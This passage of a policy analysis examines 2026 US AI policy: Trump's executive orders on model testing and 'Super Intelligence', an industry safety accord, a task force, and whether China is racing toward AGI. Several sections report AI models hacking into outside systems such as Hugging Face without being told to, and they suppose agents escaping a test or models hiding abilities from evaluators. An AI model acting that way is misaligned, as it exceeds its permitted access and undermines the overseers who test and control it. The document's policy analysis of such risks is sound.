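Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He opened the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In the next paragraph he wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also brings "new national security considerations". The order has four main parts:

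- Cyber defence: agencies had 30 days to begin strengthening military, intelligence and civilian networks. The federal cybersecurity agency would help states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, to obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.
- A clearinghouse: the Treasury would work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, and distribute the patches.
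- Classified benchmarks: officials had 60 days to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
- Early access: developers may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose.

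Trump also told the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order counts the 30 days of early access back from a model's release to trusted partners, who get it before the public does. Many news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. Trump set no length for the trusted partners' stage, so a company that followed the whole procedure might hold a model back from the public for well over a month.

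Trump wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This is weaker than forbidding agencies to require licences, which is how reports also described the order. Officials gained no new power to block a release, but they kept the powers they already had under other laws.

### How the race justified testing and shortened it

The AI Action Plan had argued that American models show what adversaries will soon have, and Mythos made that argument urgent. "Imagine if China or some non-state actor were ahead of us," Bessent said in Fox News' *Bessent says Trump's 'economic fury' is 'suffocating' Iranian regime*. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in June that even a six-day lead would matter. A lead that long would give the United States time to find and close holes in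 its own systems, or give a rival time to plan an attack.

Mast's example is a good argument for delaying public release. A six-day lead protects a hospital only if someone uses the time to patch its software. Giving defenders the model first lets them do this, and any public release before the patches helps attackers.

But people who see AI as a race also count each day of review as a loss. On 23 June, three weeks after Trump signed the order, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. He said China was willing to discuss AI only because America was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). In April he had said more bluntly, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over" (Star-Telegram, *Scott Bessent has an urgent message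 for all Americans*).

Bessent was one of the officials who had argued for more oversight, and Mueller reports that he helped shape the order. In the same June speech, he described a "very difficult calculus, in terms of innovation and safety", and said its purpose was to "maintain our lead" over China. On this reasoning, a safety test is worth running if it protects the lead. But being ahead of China would not help the banks if a criminal in Ohio used an American model to shut down Fedwire.

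A review postpones a model's release without stopping development, because the company can train its next model while officials test the current one. Foreign competitors also cannot question the model to copy it before they have access. The delay mainly means lost sales and later use of the model, which are real losses but much smaller than losing three months of research. AISI's estimate gives a rough idea of that larger loss. If the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 16 percent in 30 days and about 55 percent in 90, so a country that stopped all work for 90 days would fall noticeably behind.

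Officials have not published an estimate of how long a thorough test takes, so it is hard to judge whether 30 days is enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a review too short to find the risks as one way the order could fail.

### Compared with Biden's reporting duty

Trump's order revived an idea from Biden's: that the government should learn about dangerous models early. The two orders pursue it differently.

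| | Biden's order of 2023 | Trump's order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for companies above the threshold | Voluntary |
| Threshold | Public, based on the computing operations used in training | Classified, based on hacking ability |
| What the government receives | Reports on training, security and test results | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattack, weapons, evasion of human control | Cyberattack |
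| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |

Trump's order improves on Biden's reporting duty in some respects. Biden's duty relied on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger, since a fairly small model may be very good at hacking. Government testers can also learn more from using a model than from reading its developer's account of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test their major models before and after release.

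The new order's main weaknesses are that companies can decline to take part and that it covers only one kind of danger, hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. So would one that deceived its operators, unless it could also break into computers. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to AI security. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* likewise finds that, judging by leaks, the review leaves out many core safety concerns.

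Brianna Rosen of IAPS was more favourable, and thought the order began to build "the institutional foundations" that the government would need as AI advances. That is plausible, since officials who can receive and test unreleased models could later add a benchmark for biology. But Trump gave the central decision to the NSA, which specialises in electronic spying and codes. CAISI, which also tests models for biological and chemical weapons risks, lost influence at about the same time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a White House directive in June that curbed it.

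An AI system can also carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own. Trump's order directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI for hacking, but it has no provision for developers whose models hack without being told to. Under a separate voluntary accord, companies agreed in December to announce by the end of the month controls on unexpected access to outside systems, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

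### What has happened since June

Officials imposed mandatory controls before they had finished designing the voluntary system. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this effectively took both models off the market while the company strengthened their security. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and Google gave the government early access to a model built for cybersecurity.

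What happened to Anthropic gave other companies a strong reason to volunteer. The export controls took two of the country's most capable models off sale, which shows that Trump's officials would give up some of America's lead when a danger worried them enough. The order's 30-day limit may even suit developers, because an export control can last as long as officials choose.

The Treasury's clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, opened in July. On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework for early access by the deadline, but would not reveal the contents. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, staff went through the framework with companies including Meta,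 Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Chris McGuire, the former official who had criticised the chip sales to China, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

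Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. That reason does not apply to the rules on confidentiality or on who may become a trusted partner. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* points out that companies outside the meeting have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. In Paris, Vance had asked whether AI rules served the public or the large companies that requested them, yet these rules were available to the large companies and not to the public.

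In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MITRE's, assess the evaluations independently, and that the measurement agency publish criteria for trusted partners. Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take more time, but she considers the delay manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

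## The renaming order, the company accord and the task force, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that they coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also backed the call, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Over roughly the next three weeks, Trump responded with a new name for the technology, a voluntary agreement with six companies, and a task force.

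### "A winner and a loser"

Trump at first dismissed the warnings, repeatedly calling them a "hoax" and blaming "negative forces" for raising them, Hindustan Times reports. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he criticised claims that AI could "kill us all". He said the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law-enforcement powers, but he would not "stifle growth", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

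The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control". He said that Americans' elected representatives would "legislate and regulate" for them, and that other countries should do the same. Yet in March the White House had asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to stop the states from regulating how companies develop AI, which would leave those representatives little room to regulate AI.

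Trump described AI as a race at the White House on 29 September. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would be "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Five days later he wrote that "many say" the technology is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the Internet", as quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Some news reports left out "many say" and presented the comparison as his own claim.

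The two statements don't fit together well. Later adopters of steam also benefited from the Industrial Revolution. For AI to have a single winner, it would have to be more like a decisive weapon than like steam. An official who believed AI was like that would have good reason to worry about whether the winner could control what it had built.

Scott Kupor, who helps lead Trump's task force, gave a better argument against slowing down in a television interview on 12 October. He said "there is no magical kill switch" because adversaries would keep advancing even if America slowed, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Vance had made the same point in 2025. It is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but Amodei had also asked for global cooperation, and Kupor's argument does not show that this would fail.

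Kupor added that companies which believe they are releasing harmful products they cannot control should take their existing legal responsibilities seriously. That is a fair reply to any single company, but it does less to answer Amodei's proposal for coordination, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that does not. Competitors who agreed to slow down could also break antitrust law, so they might need the government's help.

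### Executive Order 14434

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, and he told the General Assembly that it makes the technology "sound fake". On 29 September, hours after hosting nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch, he signed an order to replace the word. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order's full text.

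In the order, Trump writes that America stands at the forefront of "a new technological revolution in intelligence". He argues that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence, so "Super Intelligence" better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The order mentions neither China nor any risk. It describes AI only as a revolution, while Trump's speeches also describe it as a race.

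The executive branch must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It also "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". Trump does not explain what that means for an agency that receives a letter about artificial intelligence, for example, or for a body with "AI" in its name, such as CAISI. Agencies do not have to change old regulations, contracts or grants. The site menu on the order's official page, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), still listed "Lead the World in AI" as a top priority.

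The legal definition stayed the same because Congress wrote it and a president cannot rewrite a statute. Under the order, SI means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statutory definition, as given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the near-term effects will probably be procedural and administrative, but it could cause confusion if federal documents use one term while state laws and international standards use another.

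Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a new definition that reflects the abilities described in the order. No draft appears to have become public by then. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order requires him to send the draft only to the president.

The draft matters more than the renaming because many federal grants, contracts and reporting duties rely on the current definition. If Congress narrowed it to the most capable models, a rule on government purchases might no longer cover a simple program that scores people's benefit claims. If Congress borrowed the order's phrase about unlocking "new forms of creativity", judges might have to decide whether that covers software such as spam filters. Mondaq notes that the package could also pre-empt state laws. Any such bill would need votes from Democrats, who will control both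 chambers from January.

In October, Trump called anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. On the day of the deadline, he attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial" and claimed that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. The SEC, which regulates financial markets, might be able to tell listed companies which words to use in their filings, but it does not regulate what a television presenter says.

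### The polling behind the new name

Hindustan Times describes the renaming as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, which many Americans blame for higher electricity prices and lost jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll, first reported by Bloomberg, in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

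The order gives accuracy as the reason and does not mention polls. But Trump told the General Assembly that the new name "sounds much better", which supports the newspaper's explanation. The poll helps explain why he wanted a new name but gives little reason to think one would work. A new name does not give people who want stricter rules what they want, and "super" could make the technology sound more alarming. By late November, Hindustan Times judged that the term had failed to gain acceptance.

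### A name that researchers already used

Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing technical term. On the day he signed the order, the administration opened America.gov, a website that the White House says will use "Super Intelligence" to help people find government services. The official term now covers tools like this, which researchers would not call superintelligence.

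The confusion makes warnings easier to dismiss. When researchers say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, they mean a system that does not exist yet. Someone who has learned the official usage may think they mean the chatbot on a government website and find the warning absurd.

The renaming also affects what officials appear to be claiming. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" is at least arguable in the research sense, because the first country to build such a system might gain a lead that nobody could close. In the official sense, dozens of countries already have super intelligence, so there is no obvious prize to win. Kratsios' speech to the Security Council is ambiguous in the same way. It doesn't make clear whether he was rejecting worldwide regulation of ordinary AI or international limits on a system that could escape human control. A government could sensibly reject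 the first and want the second.

### The accord, clause by clause

The second document of 29 September is the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the White House that day but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

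The signatories state that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and commit to four layers of controls and audits. CNA reports that members of the task force met company representatives on 3 December and agreed dates for each layer.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
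| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and see that problems are fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the safeguards work | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | Oversee the process through independent directors, who receive the internal and external reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January |

The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they would take the steps whether or not a law required it.

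The accord covers more dangers than Trump's June order on testing advanced models, which deals only with hacking. The companies agreed to monitor alignment and to prevent the kind of break-in that their own agents had carried out that summer. Trump had spent the previous week ridiculing warnings about AI, but the accord he signed treats loss of control as a practical problem.

The commitments are much weaker on verification. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. An auditor checks whether a company's safeguards work as intended, but the company decides what they are meant to do. If a company chooses to block only explicit requests for help with a biological weapon, an auditor could confirm that the block works as intended even if the model still answers the same questions when a user words them more carefully.

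The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to send the findings to the government or publish them. The layers also include no rule for when a company must hold back a model. The minimum standards due in January could add some of these requirements, but the White House describes them as internal standards.

The board committees also depend on directors who can resist pressure, and events at Nvidia give an early reason to doubt that they can. On 17 November its board said it did not intend to bring back Huang, who had resigned as chief executive five days earlier. By 23 November it had reinstated him after Trump and Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Choosing a chief executive is different from reviewing a model's safety, but if the White House can change a board's mind about who runs the company, it could also try to change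 its mind about safety when America might lose its lead by delaying a release.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October in a post on his social network. He wrote that it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in the technology and protect the public's interests. It would also handle the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

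Clayton chairs the force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members. According to Hindustan Times, Hegseth is also a member, and the outside participants include Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

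Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber. Their experience is mainly in law, finance and business, so they will depend on others for technical judgments about AI. Clayton used the familiar language of a race when he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

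*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. The White House had released few details, but according to media reports summarised by Hindustan Times, the task force will study AI's risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply, along with threats to biosecurity. It has 120 days to give Trump a report, which must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. If the period began on 15 October, the report is due around 12 February 2027.

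One item in the reported charter goes further than the accord by directing the force to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The force would have an existing rule to draw on, because New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state. When the force started work, it was already telling companies to report incidents and warned them, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

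Kupor was even firmer in his October interview, according to MeriTalk. He said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had complied. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. He also pointed to product-liability law as a way to hold developers to account. But the White House's March proposal to shield developers from state penalties for other people's crimes would rule out one way of holding them to account.

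### Talks with China

On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. In a statement the next day, China instead called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments planned a further exchange by November.

An incident channel would be useful even if neither country trusts the other. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing might think the US government was behind the attack, and a quick call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. The channel would not limit what either country builds, so they could use it while still racing.

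Officials can also use the dialogue to test Vance's worry that China might not pause, by finding out whether China would accept limits that each side could check. But it is hard to see why China would agree if it believed Trump's statement four days later that there would be one winner and one loser.

### Quicker than a treaty, weaker than a law

Critics call the accord self-regulation. Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called their commitments "morally binding", CBS News reports. Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Representative Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce concrete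 protections or be a public-relations exercise.

The best defence of the accord is that it was quick. Even weak controls are worth having if they start soon, and the companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his essay and promised to have auditors in place three months after that. A treaty with China would need negotiations, some way to check compliance, and normally the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. It might take years, and American companies could release many new models in the meantime.

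But a treaty is the wrong comparison, because the accord covers what American companies do inside their own laboratories, which Congress could regulate without China's agreement. The FRONTIER Act would make audits compulsory. Congress had not passed it by December, but Trump could have asked for it. The government can also impose binding rules quickly, as it did in June with its export controls on two Anthropic models.

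Clayton's own example also supports binding rules. He expects the oversight of AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve, Hindustan Times reports. The accord's outside auditors and board committees resemble the ones that check public companies' accounts. But public companies have to follow common accounting standards and publish the results, and the SEC can punish them if they lie, while the AI companies' auditors have no such authority behind them. During Clayton's time as chairman, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express.

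Some of the pressure for binding rules now comes from business. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory incident reports, liability rules, and government power to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks. In the House, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI failures and inform Congress. Trump's task force could also recommend compulsory rules in February. Clayton should know before he reports whether the companies have hired their auditors, because the last of their deadlines falls on 31 January.

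## Whether China is running the same race

When Trump said in September 2026 that AI would have "a winner and a loser", he assumed that China and the United States were trying to win the same thing. Members of his cabinet speak as if that were settled. In clips played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Bessent says China is "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Michael Froman writes in *China, United States and AI Race* that who leads may depend on how one defines the competition, and that Americans tend to define it as a race to AGI.

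Chinese developers are close behind American ones, but the public evidence suggests that China's government is mainly pursuing something other than AGI.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

The evidence available for 2026 consists of tests of models, estimates of how many months one group of models trails another, and counts of money and buildings. The test results come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The estimates come from Epoch AI and from CAISI, the federal testing centre.

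| What is compared | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes on the best American and best Chinese model (Stanford HAI) | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7 percent |
| Best closed models and best open-weight models, on an index of many tests (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| The most capable models and China's DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
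| Private investment in AI (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | $285.9 billion to $12.4 billion, or 23 times |
| Number of data centres (MeriTalk, citing Stanford) | 2026 report | 5,427, more than ten times any other country |

The votes come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. It rates models roughly as chess federations rate players. With the usual chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is:

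1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

With a gap of 39 points, voters would prefer the Chinese model's answer about 44 times in 100. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed".

The 2.7 percent gap means very little. If Arena took 1,000 points off every score, voters' preferences would stay the same but the gap would become 8.4 percent. The gap also has no common scale with the 23-fold lead in investment. The Next Web (2026) sets the two side by side, giving the gap as "less than three percentage points", which makes American spending look almost pointless. Arena measures which answers voters like, and many models now answer everyday questions well, so officials can't tell from a close vote whether a Chinese model can hack into a bank. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies can raise their scores by adapting models to the site.

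Estimates in months are easier to interpret, but these two measure different things. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena in March, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was not open-weight. The lag also varies by task. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

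Public tests may understate how far behind the trailing models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on published questions, on purpose or by accident. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight, though that may be a coincidence. The post also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade their performance.

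All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Companies in both countries may have better models that they haven't released, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview from the public, so nobody outside the companies knows the true lag.

The flaw in spending figures is that they count only private money, while much of China's comes from the state. Stanford HAI reports an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Adding the $56 billion of Chinese public spending in 2025 that the White House economists cited would cut the American lead from 23 times to about four, though that ratio still leaves out American public spending.

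Four times the spending has given the United States a lead of only months. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* partly explains why. Chinese developers, short of chips, have worked hard on efficiency. One method is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Some developers also train on the answers of American models, but Brookings considers this only a partial explanation, because Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. American companies are also spending heavily on unfinished data centres, so their 2025 spending may widen the lead later.

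China's lag in months is the most useful number for an official deciding how much delay America can accept. If China is four to eight months behind, stopping all American development for 30 days would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. The review in Trump's June order uses up less because development continues during it. A year-long pause would let Chinese developers catch up if they carried on as before, whether or not they thought of themselves as racing.

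### What Beijing says it wants

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. It sets adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of more than 70 percent of potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in fields that include science, manufacturing, consumer services and government. As Transformer points out, the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

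Chinese officials describe AI much as Vance did in Paris. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the country's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. China's plan fits Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

President Xi Jinping has been less one-sided. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he told officials to stress practical applications and said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. But he also called for self-reliance and for the "whole-nation system", in which the state directs money, companies and scientists towards a strategic technology. This suggests that China expects a long contest.

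China's latest Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI. In it, the government says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious and uncommitted. It also notes that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that surpasses people. Both readings are reasonable, but the wording could also be vague because the government has not decided what to do or does not want to say so publicly.

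The Chinese government's actions are better evidence. Transformer reports that China has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy, to protect China's own chipmakers. That decision makes more sense for a government preparing for twenty years of rivalry than for one that expects the contest to end within two.

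Beijing also imposes some rules at home that slow its AI companies. Public chatbots must undergo security assessments, and companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. The State Council has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, according to an essay in The Wire China. Many of the existing rules protect the Communist Party's control of speech, so they are weak evidence of whether officials fear losing control of AI. But they are evidence against the claim that China would never slow its companies down for any reason.

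China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. It could help governments agree on safety rules, but it could also give China more influence over technical standards, which the US AI Action Plan describes as a reward for winning the race.

Chinese policy therefore aims mostly at wide use of AI in industry, with AGI as a subject of research. But China is competing hard, and in places succeeding, in the race as Krishnan defines it, where winning means market share. Brookings reports that developers have downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on a model from Alibaba.

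### The argument that American companies are racing each other

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of frontier AI at Cambridge, set out the case against the official picture in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He disputed the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his statement that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

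He thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader in such a race keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). But he objects that China's government has not acted as if it believed this.

In the Wire China essay, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that a race to AGI exists but "is being run between U.S. companies", which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. Spending figures support their argument. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

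Companies also gain from the idea of a race with China. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The claim could still be true, but officials have reason to check it with someone who doesn't stand to profit from it.

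Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say Washington's sale of H200s suggests it is not racing consistently either. These publications are not independent confirmations, because a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work. Two of them had already denied in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that an AGI race was under way.

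### The case that China is racing after all

Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, say openly that they want AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has called it his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg headline that Amadori and colleagues cite. If Altman's ambitions count as evidence that the United States is racing, Wu's should count as evidence that China is too.

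These companies also have stronger models than one would expect from their budgets. In *Are Open Models Catching Up*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If one of these companies came close to AGI, the Communist Party could take an interest very quickly, so the government's lack of a programme today is weak evidence of what it would do then.

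The state has also funded AI for years. In 2017 it set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the guidance funds then invested large sums. Its armed forces are interested too. China's 2019 defence white paper says "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the Pentagon lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as linked to the Chinese military.

Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks there are two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. His view fits the evidence better than either official rhetoric or the claim that there is no race. Chinese companies compete with American ones, and the two governments compete over markets, chips and military uses. They can compete in these ways without Beijing rushing towards superintelligence. A drone that finds its own target is useful without AGI, and China's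 guidance funds have backed many kinds of AI firms.

People who favour racing often also claim that China would race whatever the United States did, as *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes. This is a prediction, so evidence about China's present policy can neither refute nor support it. Officials who rely on it should explain why China has turned chips away if it intends to race regardless.

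### The missile gap, 1957–1961

American officials have previously misjudged how hard a rival was racing. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the other services.

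John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish the secret evidence. After satellites photographed much more of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States had dozens.

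The Soviet Union was a rival with nuclear missiles, so the Americans had reason to watch it. Their mistake was to assume that it was building as many missiles as it could. US officials could make the same mistake about AI if they treat a Chinese company's strong model as proof that the state plans to build superintelligence.

The comparison is imperfect. In 1960 many Americans wrongly believed they were behind the Soviet Union in missiles, whereas Trump's officials say the US is ahead in AI, and test results support this. Any mistake now would be about China's aims. Aims are harder to observe than launch pads, but a state project to build AGI would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide.

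### How a mistaken belief can start a real race

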